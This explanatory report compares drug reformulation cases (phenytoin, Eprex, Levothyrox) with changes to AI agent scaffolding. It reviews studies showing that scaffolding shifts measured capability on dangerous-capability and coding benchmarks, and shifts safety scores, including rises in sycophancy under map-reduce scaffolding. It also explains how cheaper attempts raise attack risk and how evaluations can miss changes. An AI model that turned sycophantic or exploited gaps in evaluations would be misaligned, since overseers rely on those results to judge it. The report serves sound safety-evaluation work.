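Epoetin is a biological medicine, a large protein that living cells produce. Such proteins vary slightly from molecule to molecule, and laboratory tests may not detect every difference in their structure. ICH guideline Q5E covers manufacturing changes to these products. Its European edition is EMA's *Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005).

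Under Q5E, a company has to show that the product is comparable before and after the change. The two versions must be "highly similar", though not necessarily identical, and the company must know enough about the product to be confident that any differences will not harm safety or effectiveness. The company first compares quality data, such as structure, biological activity, impurities and stability, against criteria set in advance. If laboratory work is enough to establish comparability, the company does not need animal or clinical studies. Otherwise, the additional evidence it needs depends on the product and the type of doubt.

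| Result of the quality comparison | What follows |
|---|---|
| Highly similar, with no harm foreseen | The products are comparable |
| Apparently highly similar, but the tests could not detect differences that might matter | Consider further laboratory tests, or animal or clinical studies |
| Some differences, but data and experience justify expecting no harm | The products can count as comparable |
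| Some differences, and the company cannot exclude harm | Consider animal or clinical studies, since more quality data are unlikely to settle the matter |
| Differences so large that the products are not highly similar | The products are not comparable, and the guideline goes no further |

The second result is the easiest to overlook because its data look the same as the first's. The two differ in whether the tests could have found a problem, so EMA generally considers the routine tests on each batch inadequate for judging a manufacturing change. The company chose those tests to confirm normal quality, and a change may introduce an impurity that they were not designed to detect. Where it helps, the company should measure the same property with methods based on different physical or biological principles, since one method may detect a problem that another misses.

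Some differences also take time to appear. A trace of a protein-cutting enzyme, for instance, may become evident only when the product degrades in storage. The effects of successive changes can add up, so the company should consider their cumulative effect as well as that of the latest change. If the new version is significantly safer or more effective, the two may not be comparable, although regulators may still accept the change.

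### Phenytoin: a filler that was not inert

Phenytoin prevents epileptic seizures, and its safe and effective range is narrow, at 10 to 20 micrograms per millilitre of blood. In 1968, patients in Brisbane who took one brand of phenytoin capsule began to show signs of poisoning. The labelled dose was the same, but the manufacturer had replaced the filler, calcium sulphate, with lactose.

Silva and colleagues recount the investigation that Bochner and colleagues published in the early 1970s. Patients had absorbed less of the drug from the old capsules, and Bochner's team recovered phenytoin from their faeces. Almost 25% of the phenytoin in those capsules already had altered solubility, and the team suspected that it had formed a calcium salt. Doctors had presumably been adjusting doses to a capsule that delivered less than its label implied. The lactose version delivered more, so the same dose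 became too high.

Blood-level studies were not yet routinely required for a new filler, so the main assurance was probably that each capsule contained the right amount of drug. Both versions did, but that did not predict how much would reach the blood. Doctors discovered the problem by recognising the symptoms and tracing them to a single brand.

A dissolution test might not have prevented the outbreak either. Silva and colleagues filled capsules with phenytoin sodium and one of the two fillers, then compared how they dissolved in water. The *f*₂ was 52, which is a pass and corresponds to a typical gap of about 9 points. The test used 900 ml of water, enough to dissolve both the drug and the calcium salt. When the researchers mixed more concentrated solutions of phenytoin and calcium in a smaller volume, phenytoin came out of solution. Their capsules were also freshly made, while those in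 Brisbane may have absorbed moisture in storage. The experiment shows that a change of filler that poisoned patients can pass a standard test, although it does not exactly recreate the 1968 products.

The same laboratory work found that phenytoin sodium reacted with lactose in water and turned brown, which could mean a loss of drug. This may be a false alarm, because products with and without lactose have proved bioequivalent, and Silva and colleagues knew of no treatment failures in Canada from this reaction. They concede that laboratory tests may pick up differences that do not matter in the body. Because phenytoin's therapeutic range is so narrow, even a moderate change of filler now requires a study in people under the SUPAC levels.

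### Eprex: a rare harm that volunteers could not reveal

Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, which treats anaemia in people with kidney disease by stimulating the production of red blood cells. Until 1998 its stabiliser was human albumin, a blood protein. In most countries outside the United States, the manufacturer then replaced albumin with polysorbate 80, a synthetic detergent, because of concern that albumin might transmit infections. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* identifies the feared infection as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder.

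Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia, in which the bone marrow almost stops making red blood cells. Their immune systems had produced antibodies against epoetin that also neutralised the body's own version of the hormone. Doctors had linked only three cases to epoetin in the decade after its introduction, but Casadevall, Nataf and colleagues identified 13 patients within three years (*Pure red-cell aplasia and antierythropoietin antibodies in patients treated with recombinant erythropoietin*, 2002). They tested the patients' blood serum for antibodies that could stop normal bone marrow from forming red cells.

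By June 2004 the manufacturer had attributed 206 cases to Eprex. *The increased incidence of pure red cell aplasia with an Eprex formulation* (Boven, Stryker and colleagues, 2005) does not describe the studies that supported the 1998 switch, but the usual tests had little chance of detecting this harm. A blood-level study lasts days or weeks, while the average time from first exposure to diagnosis was about nine months. At the later peak rate of 4.61 cases per 10,000 patient-years, researchers running a clinical trial would have had to follow about 6,500 patients for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. The drug's pharmacology gave little warning, since EMA describes epoetins as having a relatively wide therapeutic window.

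Boven and colleagues traced the likely cause to the syringe. Using chemical analysis, they found compounds from the rubber stopper in the polysorbate version of Eprex, but only if the stopper had no protective coating. In mice, these compounds strengthened the immune response to a different protein. They then compared rates among kidney patients who injected Eprex under the skin between 2001 and 2003, when several versions were on sale.

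| Version of Eprex | Cases | Patient-years | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysorbate, syringe with uncoated stopper | 142 | 308,232 | 4.61 |
| Polysorbate, syringe with coated stopper | 1 | 38,608 | 0.26 |
| Polysorbate, vial | 1 | 27,794 | 0.36 |
| Albumin | 2 | 42,305 | 0.47 |

The rate was 17 times as high with uncoated stoppers as with coated ones, but this ratio is very uncertain because the coated group had only one case (95% confidence interval about 3 to 707). Giving the drug into a vein also seems to have been much safer. Boven and colleagues attributed no cases to that route alone in about 871,000 patient-years between 1989 and 2004.

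Other researchers have proposed that the polysorbate version was less stable, especially when warm, and that its protein molecules clumped together and provoked the immune system. If the formula alone were responsible, the polysorbate vials and coated syringes should also have caused cases. At the rate for uncoated syringes, together they would have produced about 31 cases, but there were two. This favours the stopper explanation, though several things weaken the comparison. Johnson & Johnson, whose company made Eprex, funded the study. The researchers had to infer from local availability which version some patients had used. The coated syringes also came into use later, when patients may have had less time to develop antibodies and pharmacies were storing the drug more carefully.

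The fall in cases did not settle the dispute, because several remedies were introduced at around the same time and the overall decline cannot show which one mattered most. Bennett, Luminari and colleagues (2004), in *Pure red-cell aplasia and epoetin therapy*, reported that the rate of this condition fell by 83% worldwide after doctors and suppliers adopted new procedures for storing, handling and giving Eprex. The manufacturer was introducing coated stoppers over the same period, and in December 2002 European authorities advised against injecting the drug under the skin in kidney patients.

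If Boven and colleagues are right, the danger came from a part the manufacturer had not changed. Prefilled Eprex syringes had used rubber stoppers since 1994, apparently without trouble, but the new stabiliser drew compounds out of them. A new prompt could likewise make an old tool in an AI system's scaffolding unsafe, and testing the prompt alone would not reveal the problem.

### Levothyrox: the average and the individual

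Levothyrox replaces a thyroid hormone, and patients take it every day, often for life. In 2017 Merck introduced a new formula in France that replaced lactose with mannitol and citric acid. *Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns*, a chemical analysis of reformulated levothyroxine products, reports that the change was meant to make the drug more stable and did. Merck had relied on a bioequivalence study in healthy volunteers, whose average blood levels met the study's criteria. After the release, many patients reported symptoms such as fatigue and headaches.

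Critics argued that the study had tested the wrong thing. The standard rule concerns average bioequivalence, but a patient who switches needs the new tablet to work like the old one in their own body. Suppose half of all patients absorb 15% more from a new tablet and the other half absorb 13% less. Researchers average these ratios on a logarithmic scale, where the two effects cancel, so average absorption is almost exactly 100% of the old tablet's. A large study would find the tablets bioequivalent even though every patient's dose had in effect changed.

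It is harder to show that a particular person absorbs the two versions differently, because blood levels vary from day to day even with the same tablet. If a volunteer takes each version once and absorbs 15% more from the new one, the difference may be due to the tablet or the day. Researchers must therefore give each volunteer at least one version twice, and preferably both, to check whether the difference between versions exceeds the ordinary variation within one person. An average ratio near 100% does not establish that the versions are equivalent for each individual. However, a wide spread of individual ratios does not disprove it if volunteers took each version only once.

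The chemical analysis suggests ways the new tablets could affect absorption. For example, citric acid can turn levothyroxine into a form that dissolves less easily. These possible mechanisms are inferred from the ingredients and earlier research, and they do not explain why average blood levels matched. Publicity can also increase reporting, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the new formula caused harm. The cause remains in dispute, and the matching average does not rule out that the new tablets affected individual patients who felt worse.

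Australian researchers Appleton, Eadie and colleagues had already given patients three brands of phenytoin in turn and found the brands equivalent in general, but not for every patient. They reported this in *Blood Phenytoin Concentrations Produced by Ingestion of Three Different Phenytoin Preparations*.

### What regulators do about the remaining risk

An "inactive" ingredient can have effects that don't depend on how much drug reaches the blood. *A review of the differences and similarities between generic drugs* describes a patient who had taken branded furosemide without trouble, then had an allergic reaction to croscarmellose, an ingredient in a generic version. A bioequivalence study does not measure this risk, so doctors need to know which ingredients differ and which patients might react to them.

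Regulators decide case by case how much to test biological medicines for immune reactions. EMA tells companies to consider how long patients will take the drug and how they will receive it, since long-term treatment can raise the risk and injection under the skin may provoke the immune system more often than injection into a vein. Many Eprex patients had both risk factors. In the United States, FDA (2008) defended its discretion over whether to require immune testing after a manufacturing change, arguing that each product and change may raise its own concerns. Deciding case by case avoids needless studies, but it depends on regulators anticipating the type of harm.

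Regulators also watch patients after a changed product has passed its tests. In July 2018 Pfizer announced a small change to its phenytoin capsules, Dilantin, in New Zealand. It added lactose to the 30 mg capsules and, in both strengths, replaced separately added sugar and maize starch with a pre-mixed blend. The new version was bioequivalent to the old one, but Pfizer still recommended measuring each patient's phenytoin level 7 to 10 days after the switch and adjusting the dose if necessary.

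Medsafe's *Phenytoin (Dilantin) capsules formulation change* (2019), a review by New Zealand's medicines regulator, counted 1,096 patients on the 30 mg capsules and 3,855 on the 100 mg capsules in 2018. By April 2019 the national monitoring centre had received four reports of problems. Three patients had seizures after long periods without any, all with low phenytoin levels. One had a seizure before the planned blood test, and another had declined testing. The third had a test after four days and received a higher dose, but still had a life-threatening seizure.

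Three cases without a comparison group cannot prove that the new formula lowered phenytoin levels, which can fall for other reasons. Medsafe took the small number of cases as a sign that close monitoring can make such a change go smoothly, but acknowledged that monitoring had not protected everyone. It approved a similar change to the children's chewable tablets and again advised doctors to monitor patients closely, possibly with a blood test within the first seven days.

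## How much scaffolding changes measured capability

AI evaluators have only a few years of experiments on how much scaffolding changes measured capability. The most informative ones run the same model on the same tasks with different scaffolding. Scores from two scaffoldings differed by more than 30 percentage points in some of these experiments and were almost equal in others.

Nearly all of these experiments measure ordinary skills, such as repairing software, because automated tests can check the answers. Applying the results to dangerous capabilities takes some inference. Still, a model trying to break into a network goes through the same cycle of reading, acting and retrying as a model fixing a bug, so there is no obvious reason for it to depend less on its scaffolding.

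### Experiments that found large differences

In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix 500 real bugs reported in open-source Python projects, and automated tests check each fix. Epoch AI, which runs AI benchmarks independently, reports that switching the scaffolding changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15 points.

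Changing the scaffolding can shift a model's score by more than the difference between rival models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with a standard scaffolding and 55.4% with Claude Code. With the standard scaffolding, the six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other. Zhang and colleagues take these figures from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents and so has an interest in showing that tools matter.

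The widest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that runs many models through several scaffoldings. On a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks with SWE-agent, which has special tools for viewing and editing code, and 34% with a general-purpose scaffolding. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points. OpenAI notes that switching to Claude Code changed both the scores and the costs on CORE-Bench, another benchmark on the leaderboard, in which agents try to reproduce the results of published research.

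A model can also score much higher with its developer's own scaffolding than in an outside test. Zhang and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 4 solved 58.6% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and between 72% and 75% with xAI's scaffolding. A gap between the higher figure and another model's SWE-agent score could therefore reflect differences in set-up as well as differences between the models.

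### Experiments that found small differences

In February 2026, METR tested whether models perform better in products like Claude Code and Codex than in METR's own scaffolding. They might, because developers put far more work into these products than most evaluators can put into their scaffolding. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, where one sub-agent advises, several propose actions and others rate the proposals before the best one runs.

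METR then resampled its results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this does not establish that the scaffoldings are equivalent. METR's researcher concludes only that the difference probably isn't huge. The researcher also doubts that a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex would more than double the length of task the model can complete, but a smaller increase could still be sizeable.

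*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which tested three open-weight models in three scaffoldings on 642 repaired tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Mini-swe-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two scaffoldings, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit. Scores in the best and worst scaffoldings differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 points for Kimi K3, and 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest of the three models.

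The differences were also small in office work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 junior investment banking tasks, such as building a financial model in a spreadsheet, and scored each task against about 150 criteria. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9 and 53.2 out of 100 in three scaffoldings, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5 and 56.7. The researchers awarded partial credit and ran everything three times, so their averages are steadier than most, with standard deviations between runs of 1.5 points or less.

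### Which parts of the scaffolding matter

Most researchers swap one complete scaffolding for another, so they cannot tell which part caused a gap. A few experiments are narrower.

Context compaction helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's simulated networks, which take many steps to work through. Without compaction, an early finding, such as a password, may drop out of the model's context window. Compaction should matter much less for tasks that fit entirely within that window.

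**Token budget.** A tenfold larger budget raised performance by up to 59% in the UK AISI test described earlier, but METR saw little gain from a fourfold increase. It first gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 8 million tokens per task. To check whether that was enough, it plotted the score the model would have had at each smaller budget, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve had not clearly levelled off, so METR raised the budget to 32 million tokens, but its preliminary estimate barely changed.

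A larger budget helps only if the model is still making useful progress when the tokens run out. OpenAI expects the largest effect where success is easy to verify, as in many cyber tasks, because the model can keep trying until something works. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, where the model cannot see the tests that grade it, the typical failed run was 1.6 to 2 times as long as the typical successful one, so those agents had not given up early. An evaluator who has the old transcripts can repeat METR's check with very little effort before deciding whether a bigger budget calls for a new test.

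**Tools.** On Morph's leaderboard, adding a single search sub-agent raised SWE-bench Pro scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to put MiniMax 2.5 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. Removing tools can help too. Zhang and colleagues also cite Vercel, a software company that cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2, after which the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Morph and Vercel were both reporting on their own products.

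**Control loop.** Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 100 coding tasks, moving from a minimal scaffolding to a full one in two steps. First, they compressed the context, shortened the tool descriptions and made the scaffolding retry failed tool calls, which added between 3.5 and 7 points. Then they added self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. This added 9 points for GLM-5.1, 5 for GPT-5.4 and only 1.5 for Kimi K2.6. Each step combined several changes, so the gains can't be attributed to any one of them.

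A control loop can also do so much of a task that the score measures the software and hardly depends on the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. In the original scaffolding, ordinary software handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the records. On one task, seven models submitted identical, correct data. When the researchers left those jobs to the models, four still scored a perfect 1, but GPT-4o fell to 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B fell to zero.

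Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 198 multiple-choice science questions using different prompts and sampling settings. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Lau and colleagues had bankers add professional conventions and formatting guidance to the requests, and scores rose significantly. The evidence suggests that evaluators should worry more about information added to a prompt than about changes to its wording.

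MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a customer-service test, differ by 23 percentage points between connecting to its model through its own programming interface and through the standard one that many evaluators use. An engineer could easily consider a change of interface a minor technical detail and not record it.

### Why the results disagree

Studies find different effects partly because the scaffolding they start with differs in quality. It is easier to improve on a poor set-up than on a decent one, so experiments with a weak baseline tend to find large effects. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with scaffolding that had no retries, no context compression and no checks on the model's work, while METR began with scaffolding it had used for many evaluations. The general-purpose scaffolding on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard may also have been a poor choice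 for fixing code.

The two sides also report their results in different units. Dan and colleagues calculated that scaffolding explained 0.3% of the variance in their results, the model 2.7% and the task 32%, with most of the remaining 65% varying from run to run. These are shares of the variance of individual passes and failures, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a system that passes a fraction *p* of its attempts. That variance includes the differences between easy and hard tasks and the luck of each run, so a share of 0.3% is less negligible than it sounds beside a gain of 13 points.

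The same calculation applies to the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over the three models, their scaffoldings scored 53.2%, 58.0% and 63.2%, a variance of about 17 squared percentage points. With an overall pass rate of 58%, individual results have a variance of about 2,430 squared percentage points, so scaffolding explains only about 0.7% of the variance in individual results.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
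|---|---|---|
| Average score in each scaffolding | 53%, 58%, 63% | 94%, 92%, 95% |
| Average score of each model | 58%, 59%, 57% | 96%, 97%, 89% |
| Variance due to scaffolding | about 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Variance due to model | about 0.02% | 2.7% |

On this scale, a 10-point gain from better scaffolding and a 3-point gap between scaffoldings both look tiny. The experiments differ much more in how far apart the models were. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that a coding leaderboard ranked close together, while Dan and colleagues included one that was clearly weaker than the other two. Researchers can therefore make either the model or the scaffolding look more important by choosing which ones to compare. For a developer changing the scaffolding around one model, the change in score is what matters, and neither percentage is much use.

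A scaffolding may also suit one model and not another. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), Brand and Denain reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a scaffolding called Agentless. Some models in Epoch AI's runs often failed to call the tools correctly, which ended the attempt. A model's skill with the scaffolding used in its training does not always transfer to another scaffolding. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe.

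Products can fit a test badly too. Claude Code and Codex are mostly used by people who check in on the work, whereas METR's tasks have no user. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex wrote a short report and offered to do more, even though no one was there to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end even after the plan had turned out to be poor. METR's result may therefore understate what these products add when someone supervises them.

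The difficulty of the tasks limits how much scaffolding can change a score. A model that solves 96% of the tasks with its worst scaffolding can gain at most 4 points from a better one. A small gain near the top of the scale can still remove a large share of the failures. Inkling scored 84.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 with its worst scaffolding and 91.6% with its best, which cut its failures almost in half.

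### Equal scores at unequal cost

Scaffolds that reach similar scores may differ greatly in the time and tokens they use. GPT-5.2 took about 16 minutes per banking task in OpenCode and nearly 30 in OpenHands, with scores within 2 points of each other. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffoldings on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points across scaffoldings, but the OpenCode scaffolding used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Some of this difference may come from how the scaffoldings count tokens. With Qwen, one of the two models, Goose's total is roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that normally has to reread its instructions and earlier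 work every turn.

Cost affects safety because an attacker can often try more than once. If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and twenty give 64%. New scaffolding that halves the cost of an attempt lets an attacker with a fixed budget try twice as many times, which raises the risk even if the success rate per attempt stays at 5%. A developer who compares only pass rates before and after the change would miss this increase. OpenAI advises evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success where they can measure repeated attempts.

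### Noise and software faults

Some reported differences between scaffoldings are no larger than the differences between two runs of the same scaffolding. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models on 15 retail tasks from tau-bench, using all four scaffoldings that come with the benchmark. They ran each combination once and kept the simulated customer the same.

| Scaffolding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
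|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot (examples in the prompt) | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act (no written reasoning) | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct (reasoning before each action) | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score moved by 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, which was the largest gap in the table. The researchers then reran Sonnet with the tool-calling scaffolding, without changing anything, and its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, half as large a change. Two tasks went from failure to success, and the other 13 had the same outcome as before.

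ReAct came last for all three models in the table. If the four scaffoldings were equally good, the chance of the same one coming last every time would be about one in 16. But none of the differences between a model's best and worst scaffolding was statistically significant. Running Sonnet once before a scaffolding change and once after it could have shown a 13-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

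Faults in the software that connects the scaffolding to the test can also look like differences in capability. METR read transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolding, and found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. The average score alone would not have revealed this fault. METR rescored those runs. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, two scaffoldings used a different copy of a program from the grader's, which crashed the grader in 13 runs.

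### The same average with different tasks

A new scaffolding can change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. For example, a model might solve tasks 1 to 60 out of 100 with one scaffolding and tasks 21 to 80 with another. It scores 60% both times, but the results differ on 40 tasks. If an evaluation tests whether a model can do one especially dangerous thing, an unchanged average is weak evidence that the result still holds.

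In *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (October 2026), Hardy, Azam and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The runs covered 54 models, 13 scaffoldings and nine benchmarks, with the same model at a different reasoning setting counted as a separate model. The researchers split the variation in results into parts due to the model, the scaffolding, the task and the interactions between them. They estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffolding than with the model, but could not tell whether the same was true of overall performance.

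In Vats and Golev's tests, OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing a new program, while Goose and OpenCode each solved 38%. OpenHands did worse than both on tasks involving machine learning or building software, so its overall pass rate was no higher than OpenCode's. These three categories had only six to eight tasks each, so the percentages are rough. With both models, the scaffoldings also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands more often submitted wrong answers or ran out of turns, and OpenCode often ran out of time.

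Hardy and colleagues also asked whether two scaffoldings would rank the same models in the same order. They measured this with a quantity they call inter-scaffold reliability, which is 1 if the scaffoldings agree perfectly and close to 0 if knowing one ranking says almost nothing about the other. For a test with *n* tasks, it is

ρ = (*M* + *T*/*n*) ÷ (*M* + *T*/*n* + *F* + *E*/*n*)

Here *M* is the variance in the models' overall ability, *T* is the variance in how well particular tasks suit particular models, and *F* is the variance in how well particular scaffoldings suit particular models. *E* is everything left over, including luck. *T* counts towards agreement because both scaffoldings use the same tasks.

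As the number of tasks grows, *T*/*n* and *E*/*n* shrink towards zero and ρ approaches *M* ÷ (*M* + *F*). If the fit between model and scaffolding varies as much as the models' overall ability (*F* = *M*), ρ cannot exceed 0.5 however many tasks are added. To rank the models themselves, an evaluator has to test them in more scaffoldings.

The estimated reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.004 to 0.58 and 0.63 to 0.95. Many models on the leaderboard have run in only one scaffolding. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, only one of the 13 models ran in both scaffoldings. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffolding were much more reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. An old ranking can therefore be accurate for the products as tested but mislead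 once one of them gets new scaffolding.

Evidence on whether scaffolding changes model rankings is mixed. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Ndzomga that covered 33 scaffoldings and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. That study found that changes in scaffolding made absolute scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable. Rankings should be more stable when the models are far apart in capability, because a good fit with the scaffolding can then rarely make up the difference. Whether a model crosses a fixed danger threshold depends on its absolute score, which is less stable than its rank.

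### Do stronger models depend less on scaffolding?

A capable model might be able to manage its own notes, notice its own mistakes and work around a poorly designed tool. If so, scaffolding would matter less with each generation of models, and evaluators could worry less about later changes to it.

Several results fit the idea that scaffolding matters more for weaker models. Epoch AI concludes this, although its two published figures, 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, are close. Dan and colleagues ran three models in several scaffoldings, and the weakest, Inkling, depended most on its scaffolding. In the trade-records test, the four strongest models lost nothing when they had to take over the software's work, while the weaker ones lost most or all of their score.

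Starace tested the idea directly, registering the prediction before collecting data. The experiment covered five models and three scaffoldings on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires browsing and reading files. Each combination of model and scaffolding attempted each question three times. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolding was 23 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model, and between 4 and 13 points for the three leading models, which matches the prediction.

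The pattern did not hold on the harder questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the experiment, had a gap of 28 points, compared with 22 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 17 points and GPT-5.5 only 6. The size of the gap seemed to depend more on the model's developer than on its strength.

Three problems limit what the 28-point gap shows. A software fault spoiled many of Opus's runs in two of the scaffoldings, and the gap falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The plain ReAct scaffolding also had different tools from the other two, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor, which may explain some of the gap. Starace also ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, though most people would turn it on for hard problems. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a simple rule than for any particular size of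 effect.

Even the lower figure of 14 points for Opus 4.7 makes it doubtful that scaffolding is becoming unimportant. It is larger than the gaps that Brand and Denain listed in 2025 for two much weaker models, GPT-4o (23% against 33.2%) and Claude 3.7 (62.3% against 70.2%). But these figures come from different benchmarks and pairs of scaffolds, so they cannot establish a trend in either direction.

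Much of the disagreement would disappear if the effect of scaffolding depended on both the model and the task. Scaffolding adds little on tasks a model has mastered, and it cannot make the model succeed at tasks far beyond its ability. In between, a retry or better notes can decide the outcome. As models improve, more of the tasks in old benchmarks become easy, so scaffolding appears to matter less on those benchmarks. But safety evaluators mostly want to know about tasks a model cannot quite do yet, and for those tasks, a model being stronger is no reason to expect an old result to hold under new scaffolding.

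## How much scaffolding changes measured safety

New scaffolding can make a model behave less safely, but it can also change the test. If the scaffolding hides part of a question, a model's bias score may get worse even though the model is no more biased. A score that moves because the test changed is a measurement artefact. Developers need to tell artefacts from changes in behaviour, because they can fix an artefact by improving the test but may need to change the product if the model behaves less safely.

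In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) looked for both effects in 60,112 scored answers from six models. The study's October 2026 revision replaced several figures from earlier versions.

### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffoldings

Gringras tested one model from each of six developers, using the versions available in February 2026: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model answered the same questions directly and through three kinds of scaffolding.

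In the tool loop, a version of ReAct, the model could use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt before answering. In the critic pair, one instance of the model answered, a second checked the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate worker calls answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

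| Benchmark | Questions | What counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The correct answer, or "unknown" if the passage does not settle the question |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true answer, not a common misconception |
| Sycophancy | 500 | An opinion that does not simply follow the user's |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusals) | 500 | Refusing 125 unsafe requests and answering 375 harmless ones, many of which look unsafe |

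BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test are multiple-choice, so software could score them. A language model judged the refusals.

Gringras, who comes from medicine, borrowed several methods from clinical trials. Before collecting data, Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules and a margin of ±2 percentage points for an equivalence test like those used for medicines. Gringras later added the sycophancy test to the plan, after realising that the items first chosen for it tested factual knowledge about AI, and kept those items as a control.

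| Configuration | Safe answers | Change from direct, in pp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| Tool loop | 75.1% | −0.8 | −1.2 to −0.2 |
| Critic pair | 75.0% | −0.8 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 | −8.1 to −6.4 |

The tool loop and the critic pair each had a detectable effect, but both effects fell within the equivalence margin, so their pooled scores count as equivalent to the direct score. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

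### What the pooled score hides

The pooled result is an average over six models, and a developer usually deploys only one of them.

| Model | Direct | Tool loop, pp | Critic pair, pp | Map-reduce, pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy data) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
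| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |

With the critic pair, GPT-5.2 fell by 3.9 points and Llama 4 rose by 3.8. Both changes exceed the margin, but they largely cancel in the average. A company that adds a critic to GPT-5.2 therefore can't rely on the finding that critics make no difference.

Averaging over benchmarks hides changes too. Only four of the 12 combinations of scaffolding and benchmark gave results equivalent to direct answers. The critic pair raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.1 points. On BBQ, it cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions where the passage gives the answer, but raised it slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, where the passage leaves the answer open. This suggests that the critic made models more reluctant to commit to an answer. It would be misleading to call that change in behaviour a loss of safety.

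The models diverged most on the sycophancy test. Under map-reduce, the rate at which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8% on the same questions. The average over five models moved by only 0.4 points.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions. For Opus, about half of the sets of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions. Opus resisted sycophancy in only 18.7% of those cases, compared with 46.0% of the others. The two groups contain different questions, so this does not prove that the mentions caused the sycophancy. It is also unclear whether Llama 4 became more independent or simply lost track of what the user wanted to hear.

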